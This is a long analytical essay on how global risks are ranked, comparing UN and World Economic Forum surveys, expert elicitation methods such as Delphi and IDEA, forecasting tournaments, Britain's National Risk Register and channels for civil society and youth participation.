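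The UN states that all stakeholder groups agreed on the most pressing risks, but its report breaks down the rankings only by region, so agreement between groups is harder to check than agreement between regions. A comparison by group would arguably be more useful, because governments would have to adopt any joint policy. Their 83 representatives made up 7.5 per cent of the sample, so the pooled ranking could stay much the same even if they disagreed with everyone else. The final sample also had no answer from 110 of the 193 member states, which makes the survey an uncertain guide to what the General Assembly would accept.

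The survey did not include the public, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about political support, since voters are among the people whose support governments need. *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape*, by Nancy Hey of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, compares the UN's results with a World Economic Forum report and the foundation's own World Risk Poll. Interviewers for the poll spoke to over 147,000 people in 142 countries. Climate and pollution were prominent in all three, but road safety and mental health stood out only in the poll. The comparison is imperfect because the poll concerned risks in daily life, while the UN asked about dangers to humanity. Still, a government that gave priority to cybersecurity because professionals worry about it might find that voters care more about road safety.

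### What changed by 2026

The UN published its second report on 15 September 2026. 1,300 people from 155 countries took part, up from 1,111 people from 136 countries. Climate inaction again ranked first for importance, although environmental risks as a group slipped slightly. Concern about AI and about the concentration of power through technology rose sharply. Biorisks and new pandemics fell more in importance than any other risk.

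War rose 16 places in imminence, the largest rise that Xinhua reported, while biodiversity decline fell furthest, by 17 places. According to allAfrica, war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the UN's measures, which were importance, imminence, connections with other risks and lack of preparedness. Climate inaction stayed first for importance, so war must have risen from tenth to between second and sixth on that measure. The UN had left war off its list of Global Vulnerabilities two years earlier, but war now fitted that description better than almost any other risk.

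Some of the new worry was about the near future. Xinhua reports that 36 per cent of respondents expected a large-scale war within one year and 76 per cent within seven. The UN's definition includes a conflict within a single country if it is big enough and has extensive consequences, so respondents were not necessarily predicting a world war.

The regional results offer the best evidence so far for the method. In 2024, war was among the top ten risks in three of seven regions. In 2026, both war and geopolitical tensions were in the top ten in every region and in the top five in six. Governments that are fighting or arming would be unlikely to state this concern so plainly in a consensus text, but they couldn't stop respondents from expressing it. In both editions, respondents also saw the link between geopolitical tensions and war as the strongest between any two risks. This gives anyone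 trying to prevent a war a reason to start with the tensions, though it shows only that respondents believe in the link.

A different mix of respondents can change the ranking between editions even if nobody's opinion has changed, and the second survey had more respondents from more countries. Asking the same people the same questions each time would remove most of the doubt about whether opinions had changed, but it would include fewer new people.

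### The World Economic Forum's three rankings

The World Economic Forum has run such surveys for much longer, and its 2026 report is the 21st in an annual series. It surveys its own network of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. For the 2026 edition, it asked them about 33 risks in August and September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, under a more lenient rule than the UN's. A response could count if it had one answer beyond the personal details and had taken at least two minutes.

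The Forum produced three rankings by two methods. For 2026, each person picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale", and the Forum counted the picks. For the next two years and the next ten, a smaller group of 1,105 respondents rated the severity of the risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum took simple averages. None of the three is strictly a ranking of priorities, because the Forum didn't ask which risk to act on first.

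In the count for 2026, geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18 per cent, ahead of armed conflict between states with 14 per cent and extreme weather with 8 per cent. It was a weak favourite, since 82 per cent of respondents chose something else. The method also counts only each person's first choice, so a risk that every respondent considered the second most likely would get no votes.

Other risks besides AI also changed places in the averages between the two-year and ten-year periods. The World Economic Forum found that geoeconomic confrontation ranked first over two years and 19th over ten, and was the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe. Extreme weather ranked fourth over two years and first over ten, followed by biodiversity loss and critical change to the Earth's natural systems. This last risk ranked 24th over two years. Respondents evidently judged the two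 periods separately rather than rating everything in the news as severe in both.

Journalists mixed up the Forum's rankings much as they did the UN's. Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* states that geoeconomic confrontation climbed eight places to become the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. According to the Forum, it climbed two places in the ranking of likely causes for 2026 and eight in the ranking of severity over two years. Anyone who relies on press reports to learn what a community of experts worries about could easily overestimate how fast its opinion is changing.

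### Do the rankings follow the news?

A sceptic might say that these surveys mainly record what respondents have been reading about. If so, a government would learn little from them that it couldn't have learned earlier from the newspapers. The UN published its first results in July 2025, more than a year after the last responses, and Guterres acknowledged in the preface that circumstances had changed in the meantime.

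The Forum's record on pandemics gives the sceptic considerable support. In January 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Forum's respondents ranked the spread of infectious diseases second for impact. By the January 2020 edition, published while Covid-19 was already spreading in Wuhan, infectious diseases had dropped to tenth for impact and were outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later they were first for impact. According to the World Economic Forum, they were 27th on the two-year severity list in 2026, and only about 1 per cent of respondents chose them as the most likely crisis of the year.

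The Forum changed its questions and its list of risks over this period, so the exact rankings aren't comparable. Still, concern was clearly high during and just after an outbreak and had faded by the time the next one arrived. A single surprise proves little, because a good forecaster can consider a pandemic unlikely in any given year and still be surprised by one. The timing counts more heavily against the surveys, because concern rose most when it was too late to prepare for the outbreak that caused it.

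The fall in the UN's survey is more telling, because the UN asks about the whole period up to 2050, which shrank only from about 26 years to 24 between the two editions. If the chance of a new pandemic is roughly the same each year, this would justify a slight reduction in likelihood. Better vaccines or stronger health agencies might justify a lower rating for severity, but it is hard to believe they improved enough in two years to account for the largest fall on the list. The UN's own explanation is that six years have passed since Covid-19 and "attention has shifted", which is close to conceding that the rating fell because people were thinking less about pandemics, not because the risk had fallen.

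Following the news can make sense, however, when recent events are good evidence about future ones. A breakdown in relations between two armed states is evidence that they might fight, so respondents who became more worried about war after two years of worsening tensions may have been reasoning well. A few years without a pandemic are much weaker evidence about the chance of one by 2050. Following the news could therefore have made the surveys more accurate on war and less accurate on disease.

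Not all rankings swing with events. Climate inaction ranked first in both UN surveys even as attention turned to war, and extreme weather stayed first on the Forum's ten-year list while environmental risks fell on its two-year list. Asking about a longer period seems to reduce the swings, though the UN's result for pandemics suggests that it isn't enough to prevent them. Some changes in rank also have no obvious link to the news. Crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places on the Forum's ten-year list in a single year, perhaps because the scores of lower-ranked risks are so close that small changes in the answers move a risk many places.

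The UN describes the 2026 results as a snapshot of perceptions and does not present its rankings as predictions. It answers sceptics by arguing that perceptions matter even when they are mistaken, because they affect which risks people are willing to pay to reduce. Read as a measure of perceptions, the pandemic result is useful to a health ministry because it suggests that support for the ministry's work is weakening and that the ministry will have to make its case again.

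This reply doesn't cover everything the UN wants from the survey. In the first report, the UN called the Global Vulnerabilities "important pointers for prioritizing action", and Guterres described the second as "the evidence that must inform our choices". An official who took this advice literally might move staff from pandemics to war prevention because respondents had become less worried about disease. To know whether that was wise, the official would need an estimate of each danger that depended less on what people had been thinking about lately.

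## The case for expert estimates

An official deciding whether to prioritise pandemics or war needs to know how likely each is, but experience is a poor guide to the worst disasters. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war between great powers or a pandemic from an engineered virus, so statisticians have little data to work with. Those who favour expert estimates argue that specialists can still break such a problem into parts they know something about. For example, a virologist can judge how hard it would be to make a virus more contagious, how many laboratories could do it and how often laboratories have accidents, and then combine those judgements into a rough probability.

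Supporters of expert estimates want a probability because words are vague. Two advisers who both call a war "unlikely" may be thinking of 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent, and a minister who hears them will not notice that they disagree. With a number, the minister can also compare the risk with the cost of reducing it, and people can sometimes find out later who was right.

Experts can still get the number badly wrong. They may be overconfident, defer to senior colleagues or give too much weight to their most recent work. Supporters of expert estimates therefore want experts to follow fixed rules that limit such biases. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, complain that natural resource managers often consult experts informally, using largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured methods produce better judgements.

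### Delphi and IDEA, round by round

The best-known rules come from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. An organiser sends every expert the same questions, which they answer alone, giving their reasons. The organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser combines the final answers. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can disagree with a more senior colleague without knowing it and change their own minds without the others noticing.

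The rounds help most when experts disagree because they interpreted the question differently. If one puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 5 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, perhaps only one of them was counting laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Once they see each other's reasons, they can answer the same question, and any remaining disagreement is probably about the risk itself. Agreement isn't always a good sign, though, since people may move towards the middle of the group without a better reason for choosing it.

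The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi in which experts talk to one another but don't have to agree. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains the protocol to doctors who plan trials of treatments for rare diseases. These doctors have too few patients for ordinary statistics, which is much the same problem that risk analysts have. The primer recommends 10 to 20 experts, a file of evidence for them to read beforehand, and two independent specialists to check the questions for ambiguity.

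Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance that an engineered virus will kill more than a million people by 2035. In the investigation round, each expert works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible figures and a best estimate. Many researchers think asking for the limits helps mainly by making people think harder about the best estimate, though Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, caution that this needs more research.

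The facilitator then shows the group everyone's ranges, without names, and asks why they differ. Experts explain how they read the question, share evidence and look for reasons their own view might be wrong, while the facilitator stops the most forceful people from taking over. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, so nobody has to negotiate a group answer.

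IDEA has a fairly good record on questions that have since been answered. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues in bioengineering, notes that it did well against prediction markets in early tests. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using it made accurate predictions about which research findings other scientists could replicate, although the people reporting this had helped to develop the protocol. These results don't show that a panel would be accurate about an engineered pandemic. As Jiang and colleagues concede, organisers cannot guarantee that experts' beliefs are accurate, and where data are scarce they usually can't check them in advance. Doctors can at least check them later against the trial's results, but beliefs about a pandemic could be checked that way only if one happened.

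### Two formulas, two answers

The last step of both methods looks like a technicality, but it can change the answer by a factor of six. The usual formula is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is the weight the analyst gives that expert, and the weights add up to 1. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The formula is:

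log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

The table applies both formulas to three invented experts with equal weights.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.91 |
| Expert B | 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| Expert C | 30% | 0.4286 | −0.85 |
| Average of the column | 10.4% | | −4.12 |

The plain average is 10.4 per cent. The average log-odds is −4.12, which gives odds of about 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6 per cent. A ministry that acts on any risk above 5 per cent would act if its analyst used the plain average, but not if the analyst averaged log-odds.

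The plain average makes most sense when the experts hold rival theories and only one can be right. If each of the three theories is equally likely to be correct, there is a one-in-three chance that the true risk is 30 per cent, which alone adds 10 percentage points to the average. The low estimates can't cancel this out, however low they are. If Expert A's estimate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the plain average would fall only from 10.4 to 10.3 per cent.

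Averaging log-odds makes more sense when each expert has a different part of the evidence and the differences between them are partly error. It gives weight to the difference between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which most people who study rare events would consider a serious disagreement. Expert A's change of mind would lower this average from 1.6 to about 0.35 per cent. However, one extremely confident expert can have too much influence. A single answer of zero would make the group average zero, so analysts usually replace zeros with a very small number.

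Past accuracy is little help in choosing between formulas for averaging experts' estimates of rare disasters. Hanea and colleagues note that log-odds averages beat simpler ones in earlier research, but when they compared many formulas on three sets of predictions, most were about equally accurate. The predictions were about replications of published studies and about world events, most of which would either happen or not within a year. A common score for such forecasts is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. If a disaster doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance has an error of 0.0001, and someone who gave it 0.1 per cent has an error of 0.000001. Both forecasts look almost perfect, even though the first person thought the disaster was ten times as likely.

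Analysts can also give some experts more weight than others. One method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, bases the weights on how well experts answer test questions in the same field whose answers are already known. Such questions are hard to find for unprecedented disasters, and credentials are a poor substitute. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that neither a long publication record nor years of experience predicts accuracy well.

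### What 272 experts expect from AI

The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 is a large-scale example of these methods. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through email invitations, participants' recommendations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Most were from universities and other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

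The panel considered 24 risks from a classification that condenses 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks. The risks range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two futures, one in which nobody takes further measures against AI risks and one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

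Without new measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. With the pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The definition of catastrophe includes disasters far short of extinction.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
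| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that conflicts with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive race among developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent. The change between the columns may matter more to a government than the figures in either one. Measures reduced the danger from the race by about 10 points and the danger from centralised power by about 7, which might mean the danger from the race is easier to reduce. But the experts had to imagine the measures for themselves, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which would work or what they would cost, so a finance minister could not write a budget from the results.

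The researchers did not ask for a combined figure and warn readers against inferring one, because the risks are probably connected. With 18 risks of 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10 per cent if the same few events caused them all.

The estimates are also plain averages of the experts' probabilities, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. When every estimate is below 50 per cent, averaging log-odds never gives a higher figure than averaging probabilities, and it gives a much lower one when a few people are far more worried than the rest. The headline figures might therefore have been considerably lower if log-odds had been averaged instead.

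The panel was clearer about who should act. It typically scored general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, and members of the public affected by AI 2 or 3. One expert wrote that the public "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The companies that supply computing power and data scored comparatively low on both responsibility and vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so a larger panel or better data wouldn't necessarily settle it.

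Another result supports asking experts to estimate risks instead of naming their worries. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came 20th in the detailed severity ratings. The rankings differ partly because experts could pick risks outside their own field. Even so, the difference suggests that experts' quick choices, like those of other survey respondents, may reflect what is on their minds.

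### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The people who know most about a danger are not necessarily the best at predicting it. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how tracking accuracy let the organisers identify people who did substantially better than the baseline. These people, many of them amateurs, became known as superforecasters.

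In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and there are few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter. That June, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to get round these problems by rewarding good arguments as well as good predictions.

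The tournament lasted until October and had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

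*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist finally estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at about 3 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Four months of discussion had barely narrowed these differences. The groups probably differed in how they reasoned, for example in how far they trusted a plausible argument about something that had never happened. If the difference had come only from facts the specialists knew, sharing those facts should have narrowed it more.

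By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on these questions, specialists working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual specialists and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some support for using panels rather than individual advisers.

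The two groups had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On climate technology, the specialists made the larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 4.50 dollars, but it cost 7.50. The specialists may simply have expected all technology to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

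A separate experiment suggests the AI result was not a fluke. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. This is a reason to give more weight to specialists' forecasts of how fast AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will kill people, which is the point of largest disagreement.

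Short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term warnings to believe, as supporters of tournaments had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about risks up to 2100. More answers are due in 2030, including whether artificial general intelligence exists by then. Specialists put the probability at 9 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent.

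### How Britain scores its risks

Governments already use expert estimates in national risk registers, though usually with less formal rules. In July 2026 the British government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment. The register lists 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The boundaries between the likelihood scores are 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each boundary is five times the one before, so the scale separates rare events from fairly rare ones better than the UN survey's scale of 1 to 7 does. The percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate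 attacks, because those threats change faster. A cyberattack and a flood with the same score are therefore not equally likely in any one year.

The impact score depends on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy, security and the environment. A pandemic from an unknown disease scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, on the assumption that up to half the population might fall ill. A failure of water infrastructure has the same scores. Like the UN's severity scale, this scale has a ceiling that hides differences among the worst disasters.

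Panels from universities, industry, charities and local bodies then challenge the scores. For an earlier edition, government departments filled in the likelihood and impact figures on a spreadsheet, with help from standing expert groups on subjects such as natural hazards, cyber security and human behaviour (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). This process is quicker than a Delphi study, but it starts with the judgement of a department that may have its own reasons to want a high or low score.

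The register's record on pandemics is better than its critics sometimes allow. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, while the World Economic Forum's respondents moved infectious disease down their list. British officials had ranked the right kind of disaster first when Covid-19 arrived, but the preparations this led to were too narrow. They had planned for influenza and had not expected a disease that people without symptoms would spread so widely.

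Existential risks fit the register badly. A "reasonable" worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes by design, and extinction is usually one of them. The register also leaves the general danger from AI to a separate assessment, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 longer-term problems. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026), made no commitment and said the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. The July guide also treats it as one, but says officials consider how AI worsens sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks.

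### Disagreement, selection and hidden values

Critics doubt that estimates this far apart can guide anyone. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and they argue that governments should not rely only on ranking AI dangers by likelihood. They would also ask which abilities, such as shutting down a dangerous system or coordinating with allies, would help in many different scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries did well under most of the decision rules they tried. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated by at most two of the researchers themselves. The larger version they propose would need a panel of experts to judge what would work, so it would still have the problems of expert judgement.

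A defender of estimates can reply that a wide range is sometimes precise enough to support a decision. A 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' figure, means an expected loss of about 80 million lives from today's population. Anyone who accepts that figure has reason to pay for better disease monitoring or safer control of nuclear weapons without finding out whether the specialists' 6 per cent is closer. This argument is weaker for expensive measures. The decision to halt development of a valuable technology could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.4 per cent or 3 per cent.

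The choice of experts is a more awkward problem. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and probably more likely to answer a long questionnaire about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Of the people they invited by email or through other participants, 20 per cent completed the survey. Among respondents whose region they recorded, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe and only two were from Africa, far fewer than in the UN's risk survey. A body that wants all governments to accept its list would have trouble defending a panel like this, even if the panel's estimates were accurate.

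Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing experts at random from everyone eligible and recording why people refuse, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. They could also include superforecasters alongside specialists, though participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted whether general forecasters could handle highly technical questions. The participants thought specialists would give the most valid answers but noted how few there are. None of these remedies can establish which group is right about extinction, so the fairest course is to publish the groups' estimates separately.

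The definition of a catastrophe also affects the results, and scientific expertise can't settle what it should be. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, and forecasters put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.35 per cent or less. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and their panel gave several risks around a 20 per cent chance of causing one. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap between these estimates. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already do that much damage every year.

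Placing a million deaths and 100 billion dollars at the same level implies that a life is worth 100,000 dollars, while American regulators typically use a value of more than 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. The scale has no category for harm to animals or AI systems, so the researchers advise against reading the low scores for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant. Someone with different values could accept every expert's factual beliefs and still produce a different ranking.

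Supporters of expert estimates can fairly reply that every method of ranking risks involves judgements about which harms count and how much, and that a published scale at least lets critics find those judgements and work out what would change if they were different. Governments or citizens could also write the scale themselves, leaving a panel of experts to estimate how likely each harm is. The experts would then supply the probabilities without deciding the priorities, which limits what supporters can claim for expert estimates.

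## The case for giving civil society, youth and citizens a standing part

Experts can estimate how likely each harm is, but someone else has to decide which harms matter most. Advocates of participation want the people who will live with the results to help decide. They want these people to have a standing place in the meetings, where they can add a risk or object when governments remove one, because a questionnaire every two years only lets them rate the risks already listed.

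Part of the argument is that young people will be exposed to the risk for longer. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year. Someone with 60 years left to live has about an 11 per cent chance of seeing one, compared with about 4 per cent for someone with 20 years left. Most ministers and ambassadors are closer to the second group. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, adds that governments respond much better to immediate pressure than to anything beyond the next election or budget. Tilbury writes from inside the movement, as Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, but few people would dispute the point. The argument works best for dangers that build up slowly. A nuclear war next year would kill the old as well as the young, although the young would lose more years of life.

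Some people have no government that represents them, including stateless people, many citizens of dictatorships and everyone not yet born. If only governments choose the priorities, these people depend on somebody else's government sharing their concerns.

Advocates also argue that outsiders raise issues governments would rather leave alone. In 2019, 27 law students from Pacific islands began a campaign to have the International Court of Justice rule on what states owe each other over climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, the UN General Assembly put the question to the court in 2023, and in July 2025 the judges unanimously found that states have a legal duty to protect the climate. The opinion isn't binding, and climate change was not a neglected risk. Still, the students got governments to ask a question that large emitters had good reason to avoid. They needed Vanuatu to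 do it, because only states and UN bodies can take such steps.

### What each channel permits

The oldest channel is consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which more than 6,000 organisations have (Folly, Machani and colleagues, 2024, *Strengthening Citizen Participation in Global Governance*). They can enter UN buildings, attend meetings, make statements, submit recommendations and organise events (fundsforNGOs, 2026). A small group with the highest level of status can also propose items for the Council's agenda, which is the closest any of them comes to setting priorities. But the Council deals with economic and social questions, and consultative status gives no right to speak in the Security Council, where governments discuss wars and nuclear weapons.

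The Major Group for Children and Youth dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments recognised nine sections of society as partners in sustainable development. At the High-level Political Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on its development goals, the group can attend official meetings, see official documents, speak and submit text. Its members organise themselves, so no government chooses who speaks for them.

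Youth delegates, by contrast, belong to their country's delegation. The government decides whether to send one, how to choose them and what they may say. A delegate can reach negotiators whom a campaigner in the corridor never meets, but will find it hard to criticise the government in public.

The UN Youth Office, which the General Assembly created in 2022, is part of the UN's own staff. It coordinates the UN's work on youth and pushes for young people to have a larger role, but young people don't elect its head. The European Commission has a youth advisory board. EU Reporter's *Commission renews youth board advising on global issues* describes the board's 25 new members, aged 18 to 30 and from 25 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe, serving from April 2026 to April 2028. They advise on the EU's foreign investment, migration, climate and digital policies, but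 the Commission doesn't have to follow their advice.

| Channel | Can they speak? | Can they submit text? | Can they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative status | Yes, in some meetings | Yes | No |
| Major Group for Children and Youth | Yes, at the Forum | Yes | No |
| National youth delegate | If the government agrees | Through the delegation | Not independently |
| UN Youth Office | Yes, as UN officials | Yes | No |
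| European Commission youth board | To the Commission | Yes, as advice | No |
| Worker and employer delegates at the International Labour Organization | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that governments can share votes when they want to. Each member state of the International Labour Organization sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. This has worked for more than a century, partly because unions and employers can offer something in return, such as calling off a strike or changing how a factory operates. It is harder to say what a youth group could offer for a vote on nuclear weapons.

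Campaigners more often cite UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV, whose board has had civil society members from the start. The five civil society representatives take part in the debates, but only governments vote. A speaker at the UN's *We the Peoples* event in July 2026 was wrong to tell Guterres that the representatives had the same power as member states (United Nations). Even without a vote, people living with HIV can object in board meetings before the board decides, which few of the groups in the table can do.

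### The envoy for future generations

People not yet born can't use any of these channels, so somebody has to speak for them. In September 2024, governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. According to Tilbury, it was the first agreement between governments to recognise the interests of people not yet born. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) describes months of dispute over every sentence of the declaration.

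The Declaration contained two concrete steps. Governments agreed to hold a high-level meeting in 2028 to review what they had done, and they "took note" of Guterres's proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. In UN usage, taking note of a proposal means neither approving nor rejecting it.

Guterres seems to have taken this as permission. A few weeks after the summit, one of his senior officials, Guy Ryder, said the appointment would happen "in the coming weeks". It did not, and Tilbury reports that the governments on the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, the official progress page, lists its only milestone as completed, because that milestone required only a job description and a budget. The page describes the appointment itself as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and shortage of money.

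The envoy would have had influence but no authority. The United Nations University expected the envoy to help countries plan for long-term changes and learn from one another, and to report on how well governments were keeping the promises in the Declaration. A later article from the same university argues that budget cuts make such a post more useful. Its example is disaster response, where cuts might save money this year and cost far more later. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an appeal from the British foresight organisation SOIF, urged governments to support an appointment within the year. Governments that were abolishing existing jobs evidently found it hard to justify a new one, even if the argument about long-term costs was right.

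Less prominent work has continued. Jamaica and the Netherlands, whose diplomats led the negotiations on the Declaration, have set up a group of sympathetic governments. UN officials are creating a network of staff responsible for future generations in each part of the organisation. The network was due by June 2026, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 31* still lists it as in progress.

The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on "intergenerational fairness" in March 2026. Tilbury contrasts this strategy with the delay in New York because it has a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028. Officials must check major proposals for their effect on young people. But much of the strategy concerns jobs, housing, health care, inherited wealth and declining regions, which matter far more to someone who is 25 than to someone who will be born in 2150. A future-generations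 policy can easily become a youth policy, because young people, unlike unborn people, can complain when officials neglect them.

The main philosophical difficulty with an envoy for future people is that nobody can ask them what they want or let them dismiss an envoy who gets it wrong. The problem is less serious for the worst risks, since an envoy doesn't need to consult anyone to know that people would rather not inherit a ruined civilisation. It becomes serious when the envoy has to say how much people alive today should give up to reduce those risks.

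### Choosing citizens by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot instead of holding an election, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members receive a briefing, then hear from and question specialists who disagree. They discuss the issue in small groups, with facilitators who make sure that everyone speaks, and then vote on recommendations. The lottery stops campaign groups from filling the assembly with their supporters. Members also judge a risk after several days of learning about it, while a survey respondent might have thought about it for only a few seconds.

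The first attempt to do this for the whole world was the Global Assembly of 2021, on the climate and ecological crisis. Organisers drew 100 places at random, giving more populated places a higher chance. Local groups found candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked 100 members. They met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours over 11 weeks. In their declaration, they called for stronger enforcement of the Paris climate agreement and for making severe damage to nature a crime.

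The members presented an early version of their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, but it had no visible effect on what governments agreed there. Governments had not promised to respond to it, and the members were still working on the final version when the conference ended. Most delegations receive their instructions weeks before an assembly like this can report.

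Assemblies can have much more effect when a parliament promises in advance to respond to their recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's near-total ban on abortion and recommended ending it. A parliamentary committee then took up their report, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the ban from the constitution. Irish opinion was already shifting, so the assembly was not solely responsible for the result, but it gave politicians who had avoided the subject for decades a proposal to put to voters. The UN has no parliament that could promise to consider a global assembly's report, and it cannot hold a referendum.

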